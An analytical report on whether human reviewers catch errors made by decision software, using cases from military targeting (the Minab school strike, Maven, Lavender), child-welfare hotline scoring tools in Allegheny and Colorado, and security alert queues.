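Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources. They agree most about the first failure, which was in the intelligence on the building. Within two weeks of the strike, people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that the DIA's entry still labelled the building as a military target, and that Central Command officers had worked out the strike coordinates from that entry. Sources for the Washington Post and CNN also blamed outdated or mistaken intelligence, but the accounts differ on the details. One of the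 Post's sources said that the US had listed the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, at least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. This was a failure of entity resolution, because the military held two unconnected records of the same building.

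The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the school's walls and playground were already visible from above. The imagery may therefore have been good enough to reveal the mistake to anyone checking whether the site was a school.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to ask that question. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 it ended its programme for reducing civilian harm. The programme had employed about 200 people, and Central Command's team of ten shrank to one, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, although a handful of posts came back during the war. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to Erfan (2026),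 who relays the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this out of "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

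Officials cited by Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named several causes.

The claim that the entry was outdated is the best established. Several news organisations reported it from their own sources, and the satellite images support it. The claim that warnings were bypassed rests mainly on CNN's sources, and the claim about over-reliance rests mainly on Bloomberg's. Neither outlet has published documents. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los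 Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the report had been almost finished for months and that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

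By early July, Central Command had also not ordered the in-depth study that the DIA usually does of a notable strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented and said the Pentagon was in damage control, but a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the study. Central Command let only a handful of people see most of what investigators had learned, so the officers still choosing targets in Iran could not use it.

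### The dispute over blame

Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and called it a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that analysts had put the compound on a target list long before the war, missed changes in the satellite images, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a web search would have found the school. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also pointed to human error in an 11 October interview on CBS News' *Face the Nation* (2026). His company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has some historical support. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had misidentified the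 building and military planners assumed that the agency had checked it.

Others blame the pace of targeting. Defense One argues that Maven let it move faster than people could validate each step. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September.

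The two sides are partly answering different questions. A human mistake explains why the entry was wrong and stayed wrong for years, while the pace of the campaign may explain why nobody caught it in February 2026. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

CNN's account complicates both versions. If the databases displayed a warning that the intelligence was old and commanders went ahead anyway, the reviewers had the information they needed. More time would have helped them only if they had also been free to delay a strike.

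The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence made a different mistake. They showed a form of automation bias by trusting the absence of an alert, which left them nothing to double-check. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think Maven was supposed to perform.

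The military remains legally responsible for checking targets. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Under US doctrine, Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and commander share that duty and cannot accept the DIA's label without checking it. The article warns that software may have "laundered" an old error by giving it an air of analytical confidence. A lawyer reviewing the file would have had the same problem, because a legal review can be sound in every respect except that it relies on a false description of the building.

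Just Security calls a war-crimes conviction unlikely because it would require proof of intent. A charge of dereliction of duty under US military law requires only proof that someone neglected a known duty, but it applies only to people in uniform, so it could not be brought against Palantir's employees. The warnings CNN describes could help prosecutors identify a responsible officer. But they seem to have concerned the age of the intelligence in general, which is weaker evidence than a warning that this building was a school.

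### How long review takes

The claim that speed made checking nominal can be tested roughly with arithmetic. The hours of review that a list needs are

hours = number of targets × minutes per target / 60

| Time per target | 1,000 targets (first day in Iran) | 13,000 targets (first month) | 37,000 people (Lavender, discussed below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 hours | 72 hours | 206 hours |
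| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 2,167 hours | 6,167 hours |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 13,000 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 4 hours | 4,000 hours | 52,000 hours | 148,000 hours |

A cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts has 240 hours of labour a day. For 1,000 targets, that is about 14 minutes each for everything, including choosing the weapon. A cell of 2,000 would have 24 hours per target. If Cukor is right that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data, most of the difference may be no loss, but the other 3% of 24 hours is 43 minutes, three times what the small cell has. Even if Maven gathered all the data instantly, people would have less time to think about each target.

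This is only an illustration. Central Command had far more than 20 people working on targets in Iran, and the 2003 cell did not have to deal with 1,000 targets a day. The US and Israel also prepared much of the target list in advance, and the Israeli military has said they spent "thousands of hours" on it. By 11 March they had hit about 8,900 targets, so even 9,000 hours would come to roughly one hour per target.

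Someone who searched for the school online, or compared an old satellite image of the site with a new one, could probably have found the mistake in ten minutes. Checking all 1,000 of the first day's targets this way would have taken 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. Central Command's old civilian-harm team of ten could have finished in about 17 hours of work each, while the one person left after the cuts would have needed two weeks of 12-hour shifts. The US could therefore have done this check even at the speed of the first day, but it needed people with the time and the instructions to do it.

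### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most extreme reported case of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. One officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the score threshold.

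Early in the war, according to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. It then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, since the militant groups have no women in their armed wings.

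A precision of 90% is very high for a review queue, but if that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male would remove almost none of those errors. High precision also makes careful review harder to sustain, because an officer who finds that nine in ten names are correct may soon stop expecting errors. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken 20 officers about 26 days of 12-hour shifts.

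The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

Some of this disagreement is about words, since a tool that ranks people by intelligence data could be called a database or a predictor. The disagreement about review is more substantial, but the officers described what they did while the military described what its directives require, so both descriptions could be true. A log of how long each reviewer kept each file open would show whether 20 seconds was typical, but neither side has published one.

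Lavender and Maven could also fail in different ways. Lavender, as the officers described it, inferred from patterns in data that a person was a militant, so it would make some mistakes even with perfect records. The mistake in Minab was outdated information that someone could have corrected by looking at the building.

### New checks in Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, summarising a September 2026 Bloomberg report, reports that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Palantir says the new functions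 can catch errors "that human review missed".

Comparing satellite images or searching the web would probably have flagged the school in Minab. Software can run both checks on every target, which a small staff cannot. These checks also reverse the usual order of work, because people approve a target first and the software then looks for reasons to doubt it.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and nobody updates the entry, the same building can appear on the next target list. Maven also does not remove targets, so a person has to act on each flag. According to CNN, the commanders in February had warnings and bypassed them. Warnings would be harder to bypass if a named officer had to clear each flagged target in writing before it could go forward, but nothing published so far mentions such a rule.

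Analysts also have to review the flags. If 10 of 1,000 listed targets are civilian, and the software flags 9 of them along with 5% of the rest, analysts will have about 59 flags to check. At ten minutes a flag, ten people could finish in about an hour, so false alarms don't justify skipping the review. But the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who would do this work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

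Without such records, nobody will know whether the new checks work. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk comes from failing to check the answer afterwards, not from whether a person or a machine made the decision. The selective labels problem is severe here. The Minab strike became known because more than 150 people died and their families and journalists named them, but a strike that kills two people in a car may never be recorded as a mistake.

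### What happened in Somalia

One such strike took place in Barisha, a village in Syria, in October 2019, during the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by Airwars, describes how Maven's software detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed. The software worked as intended, but the detection could not show who was inside. The ground commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

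The study then tries to find out whether early versions of Maven changed the number of civilians killed. It looks at Somalia, where the US introduced the software in December 2017, and compares the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
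| Strikes attributed to the US | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a rise of that size would happen by chance at least one time in five.

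The comparison is weak evidence of what Maven caused, because shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Looser rules alone could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. Maven may have added to the harm by finding more targets, or it may have prevented some deaths that the new rules would have caused. Data from a similar region where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive could have helped to separate their effects, but the study has no such comparison.

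Shabibi's narrower conclusion is better supported. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version published by The Intercept, he writes that no evidence supports advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also says that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

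## Child-abuse hotlines, where human overrides have been measured

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used software to score reports of child neglect since August 2016 and has let outside researchers study the results. The data include what the software recommended, what people decided, and some of what later happened to the children. Nobody has published comparable records for ELITE or Maven.

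The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is software that scores reports to the county's child-protection hotline. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator to the home, using the score more like a second opinion. A person reads every report whatever its score, so no report is discarded after only software has seen it.

### What goes into the score and who can overrule it

State staff first sort the reports. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it, such as physical or sexual abuse. It can choose whether to investigate the others, most of which allege neglect, for example because a parent uses drugs. The score influences only these discretionary reports, which make up 82% of the total according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), which summarises a study by Stanford researchers.

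A hotline worker, called a screener, takes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's Data Warehouse. The warehouse held more than 640 million records from 29 areas of social services, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that before 2016 the county gave screeners little guidance on how to weigh these records and could not tell whether screeners had opened them.

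The tool uses the records of everyone connected with the report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. It draws on earlier hotline reports, court and jail records, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input. The first version also used public assistance records, but the county dropped them in November 2018.

The tool uses these records to estimate the probability that a court will order each child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20, each covering about a twentieth of the children. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. Until late 2018, the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and showed the higher of the two scores.

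The score therefore predicts what the authorities will do, which is only a rough guide to whether someone is hurting the child. Allegheny County's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". An older version with the same title described it as the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to what the model predicts.

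What the screener sees depends on the score and the children's ages:

| Report | What the screen shows | Default | Who may depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", no number | Investigate | A supervisor |
| Low score and no young children | "Low Risk Protocol", no number | Do not investigate | Staff, without special approval |
| Everything else | The number | None | Not applicable |

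The low-risk protocol dates from November 2018, and the county has since changed its cut-offs. Supervisors review and approve all screeners' recommendations. Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot directly influence their conclusions. Screeners do not learn what the investigators found, except in rare cases such as a child's death.

Supervisors do override the default. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children whom the tool's first version had marked for mandatory investigation. The figure was 34% in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The two studies selected their cases differently. Cheng's team also used recalculated scores, whereas the 34% is based on the scores staff saw on screen.

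### What screeners did when the score was wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made some of the tool's database queries return zero instead of real information, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off, and nobody at the hotline knew which. The fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see whether people notice when software is wrong, because no ethics board would let researchers deliberately give child-protection staff false scores.

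The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score shown on the screen. Their data cover 11,802 discretionary reports, with 27,575 entries for individual children, from August 2016 to December 2017. They looked for two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

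Screeners often referred reports for investigation even when the score on the screen was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. When the true score should have triggered a mandatory investigation, they were about as likely to refer the report if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if it was high. In the 11–15 group, investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the screeners had picked out families with real problems.

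Screeners were worse at avoiding commission errors. They investigated 57% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports it marked as mandatory. In the middle of the scale, scores that were too high had no clear effect on their decisions.

Staff took the tool into account, and they followed a score more often when it was correct. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool's launch, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose true score made investigation mandatory.

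The study probably overstates how well the screeners caught errors. Some scores differed from the recalculated ones because the records had changed after the call, for instance when the county identified a different perpetrator. If an investigation produced that new information and raised the recalculated score, the screener would get credit for spotting an error that did not exist at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault, but they could not fully separate the two. They also judged the scores against the tool's own corrected output, so the results show that people caught the software's data errors, but not how often people catch a score that is correctly calculated and still misleading.

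### Whose decisions had the larger racial gap

Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports to its hotline involve a Black child. To find out whether hotline staff reduce or worsen this imbalance, Cheng's team compared the decisions staff made between 2016 and 2018 with the decisions that would have resulted if the software's score alone had decided and all reports scored 15 or higher were investigated.

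The share of children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children under the software alone, but was 9 points higher under the workers' actual decisions. Shortly before the paper appeared, the county told the team that their dataset contained errors, including duplicate identities for some children, and sent a corrected one. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the new results.

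| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, software alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, workers using the score | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Racial gap, workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy, software alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers using the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The correction left the main finding intact but reversed the accuracy result. The team now says nobody can tell from these data whether the workers or the software are more accurate. The accuracy measure was doubtful anyway because it had a form of the selective labels problem. It counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed or reported again, and the decision to investigate affects both outcomes.

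The comparison is also slightly unfair to the software because, in the corrected data, the hypothetical policy would lead to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children, while the workers investigated 47%. But investigating only the children marked as mandatory, a stricter policy, would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points, which is larger than the workers' gap.

The workers also deserve less credit under the corrected figures because their own gap hardly changed, from 7.8 points before the tool arrived to 7.1 points afterwards. Their gap was still smaller than the one the software would have produced alone.

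Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger change when they counted reports instead of children and went back to 2010. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap fell by 3.3 points after the launch. Most of this drop came from reports with the highest scores, where the gap between families with similar scores and circumstances fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Staff had been declining to investigate more of the high-scoring white families, and the default made them treat both groups more alike.

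This is almost the reverse of Cheng's finding, because here the default corrected screeners' decisions. Both findings can be true. Investigating strictly by score would produce a large racial gap because more Black children have high scores, while screeners without a default were less consistent about families with the same score. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that individual screeners came to differ less from one another. The overall gap seems to have widened again in later years, though the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

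With the default in place, fewer children whom staff had decided not to investigate ended up in foster care within six months, but more high-scoring families went through an investigation that did not lead to a removal. Some of those families may have received useful help, while others may have had a frightening visit for no good reason. Two of the three authors disclose that they helped build the tool and still work with the county.

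### How workers judge a report

Cheng's team also visited the hotline in July 2021 and watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by one of the researchers, describes a report about a couple with a one-year-old boy. A relative had said the house was filthy, both parents were using cocaine and they had left the boy alone in the middle of the day. The parents' records showed past drug problems. But someone the office sent to check found that the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and the father had a job, though he admitted he was using again.

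The drug history in this file would probably raise a model's score, but the clean house would not affect the score unless someone had entered it in a field the model uses. The social worker had to weigh the relative's account against the visit, and the father's relapse against the mother's recovery.

The workers told the researchers that they looked at all the information they had and made allowances for what the tool leaves out. The model predicts removal over the next two years, while a screener has to judge whether this particular allegation calls for a visit now. A complaint can be trivial or terrifying whatever the family's history. How far workers relied on the score depended partly on how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, and partly on pressure from the organisation to use it.

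These interviews took place three years after the decisions that the statistics cover, so they can only suggest why the workers' racial gap was smaller. It may have been smaller partly because workers deliberately tried to be fair, and partly because they considered the allegation itself, which the score does not include.

### The randomised trial in Colorado

Studies of Allegheny County compare time periods or hypothetical policies, so other changes could explain part of what they found. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Staff could see a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of the households, and decided as usual, without a score, for the rest. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

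The Colorado tool also predicts removal within two years. The predicted chance of removal is 14% for a child with a score of 15 and 48% for a child with the top score of 20. The tool uses past records but not the current allegation. Teams of about five social workers read the allegation aloud, checked the score if they wanted to, and talked until they agreed. Unlike in Allegheny County, no score triggered an investigation by default. The teams' notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

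Grimon and Mills measured the effect on children through hospital records, which the child-protection agency does not control. In the latest version of their paper (February 2026), access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. The p-value was 0.068, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This small average change seems to have come largely from the worst cases. The share of children in the top 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

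Surprisingly, the workers achieved this without investigating more families or becoming more likely to investigate children with high scores. With or without the tool, a child's score had almost no relation to whether the team sent an investigator. Judging the tool by how often workers followed it would therefore have suggested that it had no effect.

But the teams chose different children within each range of scores. When the teams could see the score, investigators found an injury on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom the teams decided not to investigate had fewer serious hospital visits afterwards. The change was largest among children with the top score of 20. Those whom the teams didn't investigate later had a harm index 0.1 standard deviations above average with the tool, compared with almost 0.6 without it. Workers departed from the highest scores about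 as often with the tool as without it, but they made better choices about when to do so.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation. When they had the tool, the teams more often mentioned siblings, custody, and how the new report compared with earlier events. Almost all of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Any reminder to look at the family's history might also have worked as well as the score.

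Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool would also outperform the tool alone. The evidence for this is weaker, because the law did not allow them to test a group in which software made the decisions. They instead simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, under assumptions that favoured the software. Under plausible assumptions about the effects of an investigation, workers with the tool did better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The simulated policy would have subjected considerably more Hispanic and low-income children to investigation than the workers did, apparently without protecting them better.

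### Where people fail to correct the software

Other studies of human oversight are much less encouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee government software. He concluded that most people cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the human reviewer. Green wants agencies to prove that their oversight works before they adopt a tool, and to submit the evidence for public approval. DHS instead relied on officers' checks to exempt the ELITE app from testing.

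The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from software that either discriminated or was designed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either kind. In later interviews, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

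People can also add their own bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score and could override it. The racial gap in bail decisions grew after judges began receiving the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

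Several differences could explain why the hotlines did better, though no experiment has varied them one at a time.

Independent information is probably the most important factor. A screener hears the allegation, which is not an input to the model, and can open the same records the model uses. When the fault replaced a parent's history with zeros, screeners could still find the real history on another screen. The Colorado agency kept the current allegation out of the model partly so that workers would remember that their own judgment mattered. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a Lavender target is male has almost no other information to weigh against the score.

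Whether a reviewer can catch an error also depends on the kind of error. Someone who reads a file can notice that a criminal record is missing from it. Discrimination is harder to spot because it is usually a pattern across hundreds of decisions, each of which may look reasonable. A recruiter who sees one candidate at a time cannot easily tell that the software marks women down, however carefully she reads. Finding the pattern requires analysing the decisions together, as researchers did in Allegheny County.

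Time helps because people rely more on software when they are rushed or the task is complicated. The Colorado teams could spend 15 minutes on a hard case and included several people who might object. Experience may also help. Allegheny's screeners had made these decisions without a score before 2016, so they already knew how to read a file. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the launch will learn the same skill. Nobody has published an answer, although such workers may well be the majority by now.

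Reviewers need permission to disagree with a score, but that permission does not guarantee good decisions. The Colorado workers faced no penalty for ignoring the score, and their managers had trained them with examples in which the score alone would mislead. Allegheny's supervisors could override the default if they documented their reasons. Kentucky's judges also had permission to disagree, but the way they used it widened the racial gap.

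Screeners in Allegheny County almost never find out what happened to a family, so feedback cannot explain the good results there. They caught many wrong scores because the evidence was in the file or the call. But without feedback, a screener who keeps making the same mistake has little chance of discovering it. Telling screeners what investigators found would take little effort, though they would still not know what happened to the families nobody visited.

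### Objections and the county's replies

Critics also object to the data. The tool has the most data on families who have used public services or had dealings with the police, and these families are disproportionately poor. It also learns from past decisions by caseworkers and judges to remove children, so it can reproduce any prejudice in those decisions. An earlier investigation may raise a family's score the next time someone reports them, even if the first report was baseless. Something similar happened with stops in Los Angeles, although here neighbours, teachers and doctors make many of the reports.

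An American Civil Liberties Union analysis, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. This need not contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues, because Black families could fare worse than white families under the tool but better than they did when staff worked without it. Which comparison matters depends on whether the alternative is the old hotline or a better tool.

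Some opponents, including the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, also fear that the county may one day try to save money by letting the software decide alone. Others reject the debate about accuracy and fairness because they think the child-welfare system itself does too much harm, an objection that better overrides would not answer. But *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that families and workers in earlier research saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools.

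The county replies that the tool supports professional judgment and does not replace it. Before the launch, it commissioned an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the methods it replaced. The county has also paid for outside evaluations and shared its data with critics, which few agencies do. It sent Cheng's team a corrected dataset and let De-Arteaga's team publish a study of a fault in its software, which makes its reply more credible.

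The evidence that these tools narrow racial gaps is weaker than the county suggests. The county cites "striking alignment" between three studies that all found smaller gaps after such a tool was introduced. In the Stanford evaluation, which the county commissioned, the falls in the gaps for investigations and removals were not statistically significant, and they also reflect other policy changes made at the time. The second study is an early version of Rittenhouse's paper. The third is an early version of the Colorado trial, from which the county reports a significant 56% fall in the racial gap in hospital visits. Grimon and Mills, whose trial included only 170 Black children, have since found an error in the test behind their earlier claim and no longer find a significant reduction.

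Other governments have reached different conclusions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites an American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare by 2021. Oregon stopped using one and California abandoned plans for another, both partly because of concerns about race. The Colorado tool has spread to other agencies since the trial. Allegheny County was still using its own tool at the end of October 2026, according to its website, and has advised other governments on whether to build one.

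## Cybersecurity alert queues, where filters and analysts can be tested

Unlike a child-protection agency, a company can create test cases by attacking its own network and seeing whether anyone notices. Computer security is therefore a good field for measuring how many real cases a filter and its reviewers miss.

Security analysts monitor a company's network from a security operations centre. Sensors on laptops, servers and network connections raise an alert when activity matches a rule, for example when one account logs in from two continents within an hour. Software suppresses the alerts it rates as harmless, then groups the rest by person or machine and ranks them. A first-tier analyst closes each remaining alert or escalates it to a colleague for a full investigation. Normally nobody looks at a closed alert again, so both the software and the analysts discard alerts.

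*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one real centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that failed. In 49% of cases, the rule had correctly matched suspicious activity that had a legitimate business reason. A more accurate sensor would not remove those alerts, because someone has to know the reason. If each alert took ten minutes to review, even the quietest day would need 500 people working eight-hour shifts.

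Security centres cope with the volume of alerts partly by writing exceptions into their rules. Suppose an analyst exempts a backup account because its nightly copying keeps raising alerts. An intruder who takes over that account can then copy files without raising those alerts, perhaps long after the company has changed its backup software. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist.

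### Alert fatigue and the Target breach

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgment when people face more alerts than they can properly examine, most of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* proposes three measurable signs: the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, the share on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Tired analysts also skim by the severity label that the software assigns, so an attack with a low label has a good chance of getting through.

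The standard example is the American retailer Target, where hackers installed malware on the tills in late 2013 and stole about 40 million payment card numbers. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that Target's new detection software had flagged the malware, and that a monitoring team in Bangalore had passed the warning to the security staff in Minneapolis, who did not act. Target said its team had assessed the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

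*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites the breach as a case of a critical signal overlooked in the noise. *Breaking the Target* (2017) argues that companies with hundreds of alerts a day need systems that distinguish degrees of urgency instead of just sending a list. Both readings are plausible, but at least one team noticed this warning, so the failure may have been a wrong judgment about a single alert as much as general exhaustion.

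### Three analysts and one queue

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) gave three analysts at an Indonesian telecom operator the same 2,000 old alerts in no useful order. The analysts could escalate an alert, dismiss it or ask for more information. The company had earlier recorded 49.6% of the alerts as threats.

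| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts escalated | 62.2% | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| Precision | 79.7% | 13.9% | 51.3% |
| Recall | 99.9% | 4.8% | 25.1% |

On average, pairs of analysts agreed no more often than chance would predict. Analyst C's precision was about what random picking would give. Analyst B's was far below that, which carelessness alone would not produce, so B probably followed some consistent rule that contradicted the recorded verdicts.

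These figures are less alarming than they look. A session lasted about 45 minutes, or 1.4 seconds per alert, so the analysts must have sorted alerts in bulk. The category that the company's software gave each alert was alone enough to predict the recorded verdicts almost perfectly, and Analyst A may have escalated whole categories. The study therefore shows how differently people sort a long list in a hurry. With ten minutes for each alert, they might agree much more. The study also involved only four analysts at one company, and half the alerts in its queue were threats, which is very unusual.

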